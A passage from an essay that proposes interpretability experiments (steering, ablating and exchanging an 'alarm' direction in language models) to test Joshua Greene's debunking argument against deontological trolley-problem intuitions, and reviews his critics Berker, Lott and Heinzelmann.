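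An effect of 46.7% is close to the half in the trolley example, so the size of an effect can't rule out this illusion. The experimenter can repeat the three checks: drop any part of the direction that has no route to the output, patch the whole component, and try the exchange in the residual stream. When Makelov and colleagues exchanged the value of a direction they found in the residual stream, the model's preference reversed on average, and the effect remained after they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the relevant later components. An alarm vector computed from stories is probably less vulnerable to the illusion than a direction chosen because it changes verdicts, since a search for the largest effect can easily find an inactive pathway.

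Some edits put the model into a state it would never normally reach. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tried to ablate a morality direction, but removing it once didn't give reliable results in validation, so the researchers doubled the edit to h′ = h − 2pv in the notation above, which reverses the sign of the value. In the trolley example, this would change the alarm from 7 to −7, although ordinary dilemmas mostly have values between 2 and 8. A changed verdict would show that the direction can influence the model, as steering does, but not that the model's ordinary objection depends on the signal.

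The experimenter can avoid this problem by recording the alarm value on many ordinary prompts and keeping the edited value within that range. An exchanged value easily meets this condition because it comes from a real run. The combination may still be unusual, since the prompt describes a man being pushed to his death while the alarm value is the lower one from the switch case. As with steering, the experimenter should therefore check that the edited model still gets the facts of the case right, including how the man dies.

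Several directions may also share the work. Removing alarm might lower the score by 0.2 and removing disgust might lower it by 0.2, while removing both lowers it by 1.6, because each can replace the other. Testing one direction at a time would miss this. The formula for removing a group of directions is

h′ = h − βQQᵀh

where the columns of Q are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and β sets the fraction removed. Khan and colleagues use this formula to remove a whole space of emotion directions. They adjust β for each text so that the edit disturbs the model as much as removing a random space of the same number of dimensions. An experimenter could do the same with alarm, disgust and harmfulness.

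Their results are also a reason to test more than one kind of text. The emotion space mattered for tweets, but on sentences from film reviews, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.66 and 0.57 percentage points more than removing random spaces did in the two models, and neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Removing a signal might likewise weaken the objection in one set of footbridge stories but do little in another.

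It may help to break the alarm vector into smaller features before removing anything. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steering with small sets of features from a moral vector shifted answers at least as much as using the whole vector in 17 of 20 combinations of model and moral concern. If the alarm vector has similar parts, removing them separately and together could show which ones the verdict depends on.

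### Experiments on smaller parts of a model

*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) removes part of a model's moral processing at branch points rather than along a single direction. Branch points are layers where two ethical frameworks use the same attention heads, which carry information between tokens, but different feed-forward units to process what the heads supply. To suppress deontological reasoning, the method recalculates the deontological units as if the shared heads had contributed nothing, and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged.

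The test used 495 everyday disputes from Reddit. It compared how likely the model was to continue the words "From a" with "utilitarianism" or "deontology". The table gives the average percentage for utilitarianism.

| Model | No edit | Deontological units suppressed | Utilitarian units suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5 | 83.5 | 19.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 80.9 | 61.0 | 15.5 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 58.1 | 89.1 | 15.8 |

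Llama's and Yi's verdicts shifted in the intended direction both times. Vicuna became less utilitarian whichever units the researchers suppressed, so its "deontological" units can't simply have been promoting deontological verdicts.

Yuan and colleagues select units by how closely their weights match the model's output direction for the word "deontology" or "utilitarianism", then measure the probability of the same words, so some of the effect could come from the words themselves. Human raters judged that the reasons in the outputs matched the named framework in 81 of 100 cases for Llama and 85 of 100 for Vicuna. But the framework's name comes before the reasons in the outputs, so the model may simply be generating text consistent with the name. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure whether the model's verdicts changed. A natural next step would be to apply their edit to the footbridge case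 and record the verdict score.

Liga and Yu measured the difference between the logits for words such as "acceptable" and "wrong", which is closer to a verdict. They took 284 pairs like the one about lying, computed the difference in Llama-3-8B's activity between the two sentences, and added it to several layers at the last token. At the best of six strengths, the answer shifted in the expected direction by more than a threshold in 57 pairs, or 20.1%. They set the threshold using neutral prompts, such as one about the weather, but chose the strength using the same pairs on which they reported the result.

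Nudging only the five neurons with the largest differences in each of two late layers seemed far more effective. It "flipped" all 284 pairs, and the opposite nudge reversed every change. However, the threshold for a flip was only 0.039 logits, about a 4% change in the odds, so a flip didn't have to change the model's answer. One of the two layers was also the last in the model, where neurons can raise the probability of "acceptable" directly, after nearly all the processing is done. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the model produces the word than about how it reaches the judgment. Liga and Yu added signals without removing any, and list ablations and random directions among their next steps.

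Researchers have tested emotion signals more thoroughly. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B respond to everyday events with one of six emotions, including fear and disgust, and identified the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to each emotion's direction. Setting two to four of the top neurons in each layer to zero sharply reduced the emotion signal, and removing up to 128 reduced it little further. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. Some reduction was inevitable because the team had chosen neurons that contributed to the direction they were measuring. But stimulating the neurons and heads also changed the model's replies, which expressed the intended emotion 99.65% of the time without any instruction to do so.

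Pairs of emotions shared a much larger proportion of their attention heads than of their neurons, which may be the most useful detail for a trolley experiment. The average overlap between two emotions was 0.056 for neurons and 0.454 for attention heads, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Removing the heads involved in fear would therefore interfere with other emotions too, so the neurons look like a better target. The team didn't test moral verdicts, and an experimenter would still have to show that the neurons for fear respond to the push.

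The technique may also need adjusting for each model. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering produced happiness and surprise in more than 92% of replies but each negative emotion in fewer than 5%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to safety training. If an alarm edit leaves a verdict unchanged, the experimenter should check that the edit can at least change the emotion in that model's writing.

One study did remove neurons from a model that judges trolley-style choices. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra trained a two-layer model with about 104,000 parameters on answers from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save. The model's input is a list of the kinds of characters on each side and how many there are, not a written story. It predicts people's choices with 77% accuracy.

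Goel and colleagues used the model's choices to work out how much weight it gave each character. In one layer of 256 neurons, they found 45 that indicated which group had the greater total weight with about 95% accuracy. Removing these neurons lowered the model's agreement with the weights from 92.1% to 90.8%, while removing 45 random neurons made almost no difference. Always picking the more common answer would give 77.7%, so the model kept more than 90% of its advantage over that baseline. The model could largely do without these neurons, perhaps because others carried the same information. The data include no equivalent of an alarm or a push, but a readable alarm signal in a larger model could turn out to be just as dispensable.

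### Testing the causal order

Even if exchanging the alarm signal changes the verdict, the experimenter still needs to know what produces the alarm. On Greene's account, the model's representation of the case triggers the alarm signal, which then produces the objection. On the rival account, the representation produces the objection directly, and any alarm is a side effect or a reaction to the verdict. The experimenter can distinguish the two accounts by editing each signal and measuring the others at later layers.

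The experimenter first needs a direction for the man's causal role. A pair of prompts could state that Dana is counting on either "the man" or "the switch" to stop the trolley. In both prompts, Dana then runs along a narrow bridge and knocks the man onto the track. Dana uses personal force in both, but the man's death is a means of stopping the trolley only in the first. An alarm that depends on both features wouldn't appear in a pair without personal force. The experimenter also needs a verdict direction, computed from the model's actual answers.

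Wang and colleagues add a small push to one part of a layer at a time and measure how far the model's final state moves along an emotion direction. They divide this movement by the size of the push to get an influence score for each part. A trolley version of this method would exchange one signal at one layer and measure another signal later on. The table shows invented results for a model with 32 layers.

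| Layer of the edit | Change in alarm at layer 20 after exchanging causal role | Change in verdict signal at layer 28 after exchanging alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 12 | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| 18 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| 24 | Impossible | −0.2 |

In this model, editing the representation of causal role at layer 12 affects the alarm. The alarm has largely formed by layer 18, and editing it there affects the verdict. Greene's account predicts this order. If the alarm were only a by-product, the middle column could look the same, but the numbers on the right would all be close to zero.

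The experimenter should also exchange the verdict signal and measure the alarm signal at later layers. If the alarm signal changes, part of it is probably a reaction to the verdict. The edit has to come early enough for a reaction to appear. An edit at layer 24, for example, can't change the alarm signal at layer 20, because the model has already computed that layer, so finding no effect there isn't evidence about whether alarm follows judgment.

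Overlap between the alarm and verdict directions can produce a false result. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.3. Lowering the alarm by 3 then lowers the verdict reading by 0.9 before any later layer has responded, and the residual stream carries that change forward. The experimenter can subtract this change from the later reading, or exchange only the part of the alarm that is perpendicular to the verdict direction. The final verdict score is a further check because it depends on the model's answer, not on a reading along a direction.

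The experimenter can measure how much of the effect of causal role passes through the alarm by changing the role with and without holding the alarm at its original value. Suppose the score is +2.0 when the man's death is a means. Making his death a side effect lowers the score by 2.4, to −0.4. If the experimenter also holds the alarm at its original value in every later layer, the score falls by only 0.9, to +1.1. About 1.5 of the 2.4 points therefore pass through the alarm, and the other 0.9 don't. Holding the alarm at a single layer wouldn't be enough, because later layers could recalculate it from the altered story.

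Experimenters should take all these measurements before the model writes its answer. Once the model has written "unacceptable", that word becomes part of its input and could raise the alarm signal by itself. Models that reason in words before answering are harder to test, because a tentative verdict in the reasoning can have the same effect. An experimenter could begin with immediate one-word verdicts, then repeat the exchange just before the model first states a verdict in its reasoning.

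## Greene's argument against deontological intuitions and its critics

Even if an alarm causes people to object to pushing the man, their objection could be right, because a feeling can respond to something that matters. Greene therefore needs a further argument to show that people should distrust the objection. He has offered three versions, all of them debunking arguments, which try to undermine a belief by explaining why people hold it without assuming it is true. The versions rest on different premises, so a criticism of one may not apply to the others.

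### Philosophy as rationalisation

Greene's 2008 essay begins with evidence that people invent reasons for choices whose causes they don't know. In one experiment, people chose among pairs of tights laid out in a row and explained their choices by citing features such as knit or elasticity. The pairs were identical, and people tended to prefer the ones on the right.

Greene suspects that deontological philosophers are rationalizing their emotional reactions. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, recounts Greene's example of Alice, who explains her taste in men by their wit or kindness but in fact likes every date over six foot four and none below it. Greene thinks emotion drives deontological judgments as height drives Alice's preferences. Violence at close quarters is ancient, so humans may have evolved a strong, primitive reaction to it that hitting a switch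 doesn't trigger. In his view, philosophers then invoke rights and duties to make sense of that reaction.

Heinzelmann (2018), in *Deontology Defended*, sets out the argument largely in Greene's own terms:

1. Emotional response predicts deontological judgment.
2. Emotions do not "somehow track the rationally discoverable deontological moral truth".
3. Deontological intuitions are therefore unlikely to track the moral truth.

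The first premise is an empirical claim about people. The second is partly normative, because nobody can check whether an emotion tracks moral truth without some view of what that truth is. Greene puts the burden on deontologists to explain how emotions that respond to irrelevant features of a case could lead to the truth. He thinks any match between the two is more likely to be a coincidence. To extend the argument from ordinary verdicts to the theories of philosophers such as Kant, he also needs the empirical claim that those theories are mainly attempts to justify the same emotional reactions. *Does neuroscience undermine deontological theory?* denies that he has established a strong statistical or causal link between these reactions and deontological theory.

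Greene's own later experiments weaken the comparison with Alice. Lott points out that Alice never mentions height, whereas philosophers do cite the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Greene now accepts that this difference affects people's verdicts, so at least one of the reasons philosophers give matches a real influence. By 2014, Greene used "rationalisation" in a milder sense, to mean that philosophers adjust their general principles to fit their intuitions about particular cases, which they could do without being wrong about what caused those intuitions.

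### Morally irrelevant factors

The second version of Greene's argument doesn't depend on a claim about what philosophers are really doing. Greene defends it in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), which he describes as a work in progress. The argument draws on the footbridge experiment that varied how the man falls and had a separate group judge each variant.

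| How the man falls | People who approved |
|---|---|
| Push by hand | 31% |
| Push with a pole | 33% |
| Trap door, switch beside him | 59% |
| Trap door, switch at a distance | 63% |

Greene argues as follows:

1. The presence or absence of personal force strongly influences people's judgments about trolley problems.
2. Personal force is irrelevant to whether such actions are morally acceptable.
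3. People's judgments about trolley problems are therefore at least somewhat unreliable.

The first premise is an empirical claim about people. The second is normative and applies to any judge, so if it doesn't matter morally whose muscles supply the force, that shouldn't affect a person's verdict or a model's.

So far, the argument shows only that people are inconsistent. Someone who accepts it could become consistent either by approving of the push or by condemning the trap door. To blame the objection to pushing, Greene adds an empirical premise about how people think. Consequentialist reasoning in trolley cases depends only on the number of lives, so it can't explain why people judge two cases differently when the numbers are the same. He concludes that the intuitive, deontological part of people's thinking must be at fault.

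Greene admits that the deontological outlook might still be basically correct and that people's intuitions might just apply it badly. Philosophers could then correct for personal force and keep the rest. He hopes science will eventually show that people would regard every influence against consequentialism as irrelevant, but he doesn't claim that it has.

### The indirect route

The third version of Greene's argument has a more general conclusion. Greene compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and suit common shots such as portraits, while the manual mode takes more effort but can handle unusual ones. In people, the automatic settings include emotional reactions, and the manual mode is conscious reasoning.

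Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, argues that understanding this psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. Lott calls attention to three premises, two of which Greene names:

1. The Central Tension Principle: automatic emotional responses preferentially support characteristically deontological judgments, while conscious reasoning and cognitive control preferentially support characteristically consequentialist ones.
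2. The No Cognitive Miracles Principle: when people face unfamiliar moral problems, they ought to rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious, controlled reasoning.
3. The footbridge case and others like it are unfamiliar problems.
4. People should therefore give less weight to the intuitions behind deontological judgments in such cases.

Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if evolution, culture and personal experience have not given people adequate experience of it. In his 2010 notes, he uses global warming as an example, because everyone has heard of it but nobody has learned by trial and error how to solve it. Because such experience usually can't be measured directly, he suggests two signs that a problem is unfamiliar. Either it arises from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about what to do and the disagreement doesn't seem to come from different beliefs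 about non-moral facts.

The Central Tension Principle is an empirical claim about people, whereas the No Cognitive Miracles Principle is normative and would apply to any judge with both automatic and controlled processes. The second principle still rests on the empirical claim that automatic reactions work well only when trial and error has shaped them. Greene thinks it would take a miracle for them to work well on new kinds of problems. Whether the footbridge dilemma is unfamiliar is mostly an empirical question about people's history.

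### Whether the neuroscience does any work

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, presents Greene with a dilemma. If Greene infers that deontological intuitions are untrustworthy because emotional processes produce them, the inference is "shoddy", since those processes might lead people to the right answer. If he argues instead that the intuitions respond to morally irrelevant factors, he must rely on a prior judgment about which factors are relevant. Berker thinks the argument then depends on that judgment, and the neuroscience adds nothing to it.

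Greene agrees that his argument needs a moral premise from outside science, but says the science still matters. He compares his argument to one about juries. Research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. Combined with the premise that race ought to be irrelevant, this finding implies that some of those decisions are unfair. The research can't establish the moral premise, but nobody would have good grounds for the conclusion without the research.

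This is a good defense of experiments in general, but a weaker one of neuroscience, because a survey can show that personal force changes verdicts. Greene concedes that brain imaging isn't essential to his argument. He thinks it matters indirectly, by supporting the theory that people reach deontological and consequentialist verdicts through different processes, and he needs that theory to say which verdicts are at fault. Evidence of an alarm is limited in the same way, because if personal force is morally irrelevant, a verdict that depends on it is suspect whether an alarm or a badly drawn rule produced it.

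Berker also doubts that Greene has found the right factor, since pushing might differ from using a trap door in some further way that matters morally. Greene answers that the pole and trap-door versions are very similar, and that his team controlled for people's beliefs about whether each plan would work. Those beliefs explained only about 10% of the difference in ratings between the standard footbridge and switch cases. Since personal force lowers ratings mainly when the harm is a means, the moral premise has to cover that combination too. A critic would need to explain why using the man's body is worse when the agent's muscles move him than when a trap door does, and it is hard to see how they could.

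A more serious worry is that consequentialist verdicts might be just as vulnerable, because they ignore things that matter. If the person on the side track were the bystander's own child, many people would think this changes what the bystander may do, but a simple count of lives leaves it out.

Greene answers by appealing to the difference between the two processes. He says people who make consequentialist judgments always know why, while people often follow deontological distinctions they can't state. He also cites an experiment in which tricky maths problems, designed to make people distrust their first answers, made their later moral judgments more consequentialist. But a reason can be bad or incomplete even if the person knows what it is. Nor has Greene shown that deontological intuitions respond to personal force *because* they are automatic, so their failure is little evidence about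 whether a slower process has failings of its own. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against concluding that utilitarian judgments are correct because they come from deliberate reasoning. He also disputes that they typically come from it, and the weak effects of distraction and time pressure on people's verdicts support him on this.

A better reply for Greene is that the argument about the child depends on a premise that consequentialists reject, whereas hardly any deontologist would defend the moral importance of personal force. His argument can therefore persuade people on both sides, but this advantage in debate doesn't show that kinship is irrelevant.

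### Whether a good justification makes the psychology irrelevant

Lott's objection is broader, because it would apply even if Greene were right about all the psychology. Greene illustrates his "direct route" from science to ethics with a brother and sister who grew up apart, fall in love as adults and take care not to have children. He thinks that if people condemn incest because of an aversion that evolved to prevent birth defects, and birth defects aren't a concern here, then people with no other reason to condemn the couple should stop.

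Lott argues that the evolutionary story adds nothing. If there is a good reason to condemn all incest, the origin of the aversion doesn't weaken that reason. If there isn't, people should stop condemning the couple even if they know nothing about evolution. At most, the science might prompt someone to ask for a reason, which they could have done anyway.

Lott then applies the same dilemma to the indirect route, using the principle of double effect as the example. Greene assumes that the only support for this principle is that it summarises people's intuitions. But some philosophers have defended it on other grounds:

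- Warren Quinn argues that an agent who harms people as a means treats them as material for the agent's own purposes. This violates an ideal of a community of equals, in which others may use a person only for purposes that person can share.
- Ralph Wedgwood argues that agents are more closely involved in consequences they intend than in those they merely foresee, which strengthens the reasons against causing intended harm.

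Lott thinks that if either defence succeeds, people are justified in following the principle, whatever process produced their intuitions. If every defence fails, the principle is hard to justify even without evidence from psychology.

Greene could reply that automatic reactions also make such defences seem convincing. In one study he cites, both philosophers and other people gave different verdicts depending on whether they saw a switch-like or a footbridge-like case first. Only the philosophers were also more likely to endorse double effect after seeing a switch-like case first, which suggests that they adjusted the principle to fit their earlier verdicts. Lott answers that nothing in the data shows that intuitions determine the content of arguments like Quinn's, which introduce new ideas instead of summarising verdicts. Lott seems right on this point, because a shift in philosophers' support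 for a principle with the order of the cases reflects their confidence in it and is little evidence of whether an argument for it is sound.

A better reply is that Lott's dilemma works only when the justification is conclusive or worthless. Lott accepts that justifications can be partly convincing but doesn't consider how this affects the value of an intuition. Suppose someone finds Quinn's argument moderately persuasive and is 60% confident that pushing the man is wrong, or odds of 1.5 to 1. They also have a strong intuition against pushing, which they believe they would be twice as likely to have if pushing were wrong as if it were not. That doubles the odds to 3 to 1 and raises their confidence to 75%. If they then learn that they would have had the intuition whether or not pushing was wrong, it no longer counts as evidence, and their confidence should return to 60%.

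Psychology can therefore matter even when a serious justification exists. But the example also shows that a successful debunking argument may only remove the support that the intuition gave. It provides no evidence that pushing is right, and a person with other reasons to object can keep them.

Lott concedes that cognitive science may be significant if it reveals that people's judgments are affected by something they themselves regard as irrelevant, such as personal force. This concession leaves much of the argument from irrelevant factors intact. Lott describes such a finding as a discovery about people's lack of self-awareness, but it seems to be more than that, because someone who discovers such an influence on a verdict has a reason to reconsider that verdict.

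### Familiar problems and good answers

*Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticises the notion of unfamiliarity on which the No Cognitive Miracles Principle depends. The footbridge case shows why this notion is hard to apply. Few people have ever had to stop a trolley with someone's body, but humans have a lot of experience of shoving one another and of what happens next, so whether the case counts as unfamiliar depends on whether it is described as a way of saving lives or as a way of harming someone. Greene's second sign of unfamiliarity, disagreement that doesn't come from different factual beliefs, doesn't settle which description to use, because people can disagree about a problem for reasons other than inexperience.

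Trial and error also requires some way of detecting errors. A child who touches a hot stove feels pain at once, but a person who makes a mistaken moral judgment may never find out. Cultures can preserve a rule because it benefits the powerful or is easy to remember, and evolution favours reproductive success, which isn't the same as acting well. These are reasons to distrust automatic reactions even to familiar problems, so they hardly help deontology. But they do undermine Greene's advice to trust automatic reactions to familiar problems and rely on deliberate reasoning for unfamiliar ones.

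His best reply is that the principle doesn't depend on any particular moral standard. He argues in the 2010 notes that, whatever counts as handling a problem well, it would be surprising if reactions shaped by old problems handled a fundamentally new one well. This is plausible as a warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't show that controlled reasoning will do better, because reasoning from a mistaken goal can lead people further astray. It also doesn't establish which goal to adopt. Deontologists and consequentialists both want to prevent climate disasters, so they can ask which way of thinking helps. But they disagree about whether saving five lives is worth using the man as a means, and an argument about the best way to reach a shared goal can't resolve that.

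### Whether alarms produce specifically deontological judgments

Heinzelmann disputes the empirical premise on which this moral debate depends. Greene accepts that emotion also contributes to consequentialist judgments, so he needs the narrower claim that alarm-like emotions produce deontological judgments. Heinzelmann finds no empirical evidence that distinguishes alarm-like emotions from currency-like ones.

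Alarms and duties do not always go together. The danger to five innocent workers might set off an alarm that leads a bystander to the consequentialist verdict of pulling the switch. Someone who tells the truth at great personal cost may be following a duty against a strong feeling. Some people object to diverting the trolley onto the looped track, where one person's body stops it, although nobody pushes anyone.

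Heinzelmann proposes a sentimentalist account instead of Greene's two processes, in which emotion determines all moral judgments. On this account, the rules "do not kill" and "save lives" conflict in the footbridge case, and people usually follow the rule they feel more strongly about. Several findings fit this account. Giving to charity and dividing money equally can both naturally be justified in terms of welfare, and both involve brain regions associated with emotion. The patients with damage low in the frontal lobes may have accepted more sacrifices because they felt less aversion to harm, without reasoning any better.

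Kahane (2012) also disputes the link between automatic processes and deontological verdicts, arguing that it rests on a misreading of the evidence. He argues that the supposed signs of utilitarian reasoning probably reflect another kind of moral deliberation that is in serious tension with utilitarianism. Greene's labels make such a misreading easy. Berker notes that Greene's "characteristically consequentialist" judgments include approving of diverting the trolley in the switch case, which nearly all deontologists approve of too. Evidence that people reach that verdict by reasoning therefore wouldn't show that reasoning leads them to reject duties.

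Heinzelmann is right that the distinction between alarms and currencies remains a hypothesis, but goes too far in concluding that Greene's premise is untenable. If the evidence fits two accounts equally well, the premise only lacks support. The rival account also does little to weaken the argument from irrelevant factors. Even if feelings produce every verdict, a feeling that grows with the number of people in danger responds to something everyone considers relevant, while a feeling that depends on whether the agent uses a pole or a trap door does not.

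### What an experiment on a model could test

Most of Greene's empirical premises are about people, so an experiment on a model can't test them directly, but it can test the same claims made about the model. It can't test the normative premises this way, because editing a model's activity can't show whether personal force matters morally.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Whom it concerns | What a model experiment could test |
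|---|---|---|---|
| **2008 version** | | | |
| Emotion predicts deontological judgments | Empirical | People | A counterpart |
| Those emotions don't track moral truth | Partly normative | People | Nothing |
| Deontological theories mainly justify those emotions | Empirical | Philosophers | A counterpart, using the model's explanations |
| **Irrelevant factors** | | | |
| Personal force influences verdicts | Empirical | People | A counterpart |
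| Personal force is morally irrelevant | Normative | Any judge | Nothing |
| Reasoning about consequences doesn't cause the effect of personal force | Empirical | People | A counterpart |
| **Indirect route** | | | |
| Central Tension Principle | Empirical | People | A counterpart, with difficulty |
| No Cognitive Miracles Principle | Normative, with an empirical basis | Any judge with both kinds of process | The empirical basis |
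| The footbridge is unfamiliar | Mostly empirical | People | A counterpart, using the training data |

The Central Tension Principle is hard to apply to language models because they have no obvious equivalent of manual mode. An experimenter could compare immediate one-word verdicts with verdicts that follow written reasoning. But a model does a lot of computation before its first word, and some of that might resemble deliberation more than reflex.

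We also can't infer how familiar a case is to a model from how familiar it is to people. A model may have been trained on thousands of discussions of the footbridge case without ever having to act in such a situation, or its training may have rewarded particular answers. An experimenter would have to examine the training data to know which, and the result wouldn't show whether the case is unfamiliar to people.

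Only the empirical basis of the No Cognitive Miracles Principle is general enough to test on a model without first replacing "people" with "this model" in the argument. If automatic reactions work well only where feedback has shaped them, that should presumably hold for artificial learners too. An experimenter could train models with feedback on some kinds of dilemma, then compare their immediate answers on those kinds with their immediate answers on new kinds. But to score the answers, the experimenter would first have to decide which ones are good, and for sacrificial dilemmas that is the question in dispute.

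## What each pattern of results would imply for Greene's argument

Greene's argument has to identify what causes the objection to pushing and give a reason to distrust that cause. Experiments on a model can identify only the cause, and only for that model. The table lists six possible results, the best explanation of each, and what each would imply for the argument.

| Result | Best explanation | For the model's own verdicts | For Greene's claim about people |
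|---|---|---|---|
| Removing alarm changes only the footbridge verdict, and adding it to the switch case produces objections | An alarm-like signal drives the objection | The objection loses support to the extent that the alarm responds to personal force | Such a mechanism can produce the human pattern |
| The edit moves all answers alike | Refusal, a persona shift or general negativity | Nothing follows about why the model objects | None |
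| Adding alarm works but removing it doesn't | Alarm can cause an objection, but the ordinary one has another cause or a backup | Distrusting the alarm isn't enough to discredit the objection | A warning about experiments that only add a feeling |
| Only edits to rules or case structure work | Learned rules drive the verdict | It depends on what the rules say | The verdict can arise without an alarm, so it isn't good evidence of one |
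| Emotion favours whichever side's suffering stands out | A currency-like signal | Objecting and accepting both become doubtful | If people are similar, the debunking spreads to utilitarian verdicts |
| The signal follows harm as a means, not personal force | The signal responds to a feature that some philosophers defend | The charge of irrelevance is weaker | If people are similar, Greene needs a further moral premise |

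### An alarm that changes only the footbridge verdict

If removing the alarm changed only the footbridge verdict and made the number of lives matter there, the model would have something close to the alarm Greene describes. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, treats automatic responses as inflexible and often decisive, but says that people can override them. A model whose objection weakened without its verdict reversing could still fit this account.

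The objection loses support only if the alarm also accounts for the effect of personal force. Suppose the model's verdict score is 2.0 when Dana pushes the man with a pole and 0.8 when she uses the pole to open a trap door. Replacing the alarm value in the push version with the one from the trap-door version lowers the push score to 0.9, so the alarm accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2-point difference. If personal force is morally irrelevant, those 1.1 points deserve no weight. But the model's verdict would still be against the push, with a score of 0.9, and Greene would need another argument against what remains.

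The verdict a model gives without its alarm signal also shouldn't be treated as the corrected one, because removing the whole signal also removes any response to other features, which might include the plan's use of a man's body. A fairer correction would cancel only the part of the signal that depends on personal force.

### Edits that change every answer

If an alarm edit made a model reject pushing a man, pushing a suitcase and returning a lost wallet, that would reveal little about why the model ordinarily objects to pushing the man. A poorly chosen vector is quite likely to produce this result, since the Kantian and utilitarian vectors in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* had much the same effect. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* suggests that every moral direction contains a shared component for moral salience, roughly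 the sense that a text raises a moral issue. On its measure, the overlap between directions for dilemmas and directions for unrelated values was 0.044, compared with 0.001 for random directions. An alarm vector dominated by this component could make a model treat any question as grave.

Failing to find an alarm-like signal would support neither Greene nor his critics, because a better vector might still reveal one. If removing a refusal signal made the model's apparent objection to the push disappear, the model probably never objected to the push, so there would be no verdict for Greene's argument to undermine.

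A persona shift is harder to classify. If a model objects to the sacrifice as its usual assistant character but accepts it when playing a general, the two verdicts may have different causes, so the experimenter would have to test for an alarm in each character separately.

### When adding alarm works but removing it doesn't

If adding an alarm-like signal makes a model object, we might still learn nothing about why it ordinarily objects, just as a drug that causes headaches doesn't explain the headaches of people who never took it.

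*Social Priors* (2026) encountered this problem in a study of how models trust and cooperate with AI users. Training had made versions of Qwen3-32B respond differently, and the study tested whether emotion directions could explain the differences. The models were sensitive to strong steering along these directions, but the study concluded that this sensitivity didn't explain the original effect of the training.

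The implications of this result for the model's objection would depend on what sustains the objection. If another alarm-like signal, such as disgust, takes over, a critic can ask whether that signal also responds to personal force. If a defensible rule is enough to sustain the objection, the argument against the alarm does not undermine the rule. Similarly, someone who believes a road is closed because of both a dream and a road sign should still believe it after they stop trusting the dream.

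The human evidence also includes both kinds of change, since the comedy sketch added a feeling and brain damage removed one. If adding alarm changed a model's verdicts but removing it did not, the model would be an example of how the two kinds of evidence can lead to different conclusions.

The reverse pattern, in which removing alarm changes the verdict but adding it doesn't, would be less of a problem for Greene, because alarm may affect the verdict only when someone is harmed as a means, which doesn't happen in the switch case.

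### Rules without an alarm

If only edits to rules or causal structure changed the verdict, the model's objections would not be coming from an alarm. Some behavioural evidence already suggests that models can favour a rule even when following it does harm. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied a shift in models' choices towards accepted norms, which it calls a brake. In most of its scenarios, the choice that followed the norm was also the less harmful one, so the brake could have been an aversion to harm. The study therefore had Claude and GPT write 270 scenarios in which following a stated rule would harm someone.

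In the new scenarios, 42 of the 44 choices that switched sides moved towards the rule. OLMo-3's brake was about as strong as before, but Llama-3.1's was only about a seventh of its earlier size. These results cover only the models' choices, not their internal signals, so the brake could still come from something like alarm at breaking a rule.

If an experiment ruled out an alarm-like signal as the driver of a model's verdict, whether the verdict deserved trust would depend on the rule the model followed. A rule against harming people as a means has serious defenders, such as Quinn and Wedgwood, but a rule against harming them with one's own muscles has none. A verdict based on the second rule would be no more reasonable because it was reached without an alarm.

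If the model objects to the footbridge and accepts the switch without an alarm, a survey showing the same pattern in people couldn't establish that they have one. Greene would still have the evidence from patients whose verdicts changed when their emotions were blunted. Mikhail's theory would gain an example of rules producing these verdicts, but not evidence that people are born with such rules, since the model learned its own.

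### Emotion that favours either side

Most of the models in Sauter and Schirmer's study became more willing to break a rule when they were given vivid descriptions of the suffering that breaking it would relieve. If describing the man's terror also made a model less willing to push him, the same emotion would support either verdict, depending on whose suffering stood out. That result would fit a currency-like signal much better than an alarm against one kind of act.

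This pattern would also extend Greene's debunking argument to utilitarian verdicts. A model might object to the push when the story mentions five workers, but accept it when the story adds that one of them is screaming. The number of lives hasn't changed, and utilitarians would say that a screaming worker's life counts no more than a silent one's. The model's acceptance would depend on an irrelevant factor, just as Greene says objections do.

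Vividness would discredit only the part of the signal it caused, so a utilitarian could still trust any part that grew with the number of people in danger. An experimenter could separate the two parts by varying the number of workers and the description of their fear independently.

There are hints of a similar effect in people. The philosopher Peter Railton polled his ethics students about trolley cases and asked which potential victims seemed closest when they pictured each case (Railton 2017, *Moral Learning*). In the footbridge case, 58% chose the man and 3% chose the five workers. In another case, called Bus, someone getting off a bus can push a large man onto an approaching suicide bomber, which would kill both men but save five passengers. Here 53% said the five seemed closest and 17% said the man did, and 70% approved of pushing him.

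Railton calls the polls informal, and about 30 to 45 students answered each question. The two stories also differ in many ways, so students may have approved for some reason other than feeling close to the five.

Other evidence from humans is mixed. Vivid suffering shifted people's answers in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, whereas Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts that emotional wording produced in models. But Saim and Jiang had only four human raters, and they varied the narrator's feelings instead of the victims' suffering. If vividness does affect whether people accept the sacrifice, Greene can't blame the inconsistencies in trolley verdicts on deontological judgments alone.

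### A signal that follows harm as a means

Greene's argument from irrelevant factors is strongest when personal force drives the verdict. If a model's signal responded instead to whether harm was used as a means, his critics could say that the signal tracked a morally relevant distinction.

Railton's other cases would help show which feature the signal follows. In Beckon, the agent waves a large man forward onto the track, where his body stops the trolley. In Wave, the agent waves at the five workers to get out of the way, but another worker sees the gesture and steps in front of the trolley. In Loop, a man on a looped side track stops the trolley. The table gives the students' poll results.

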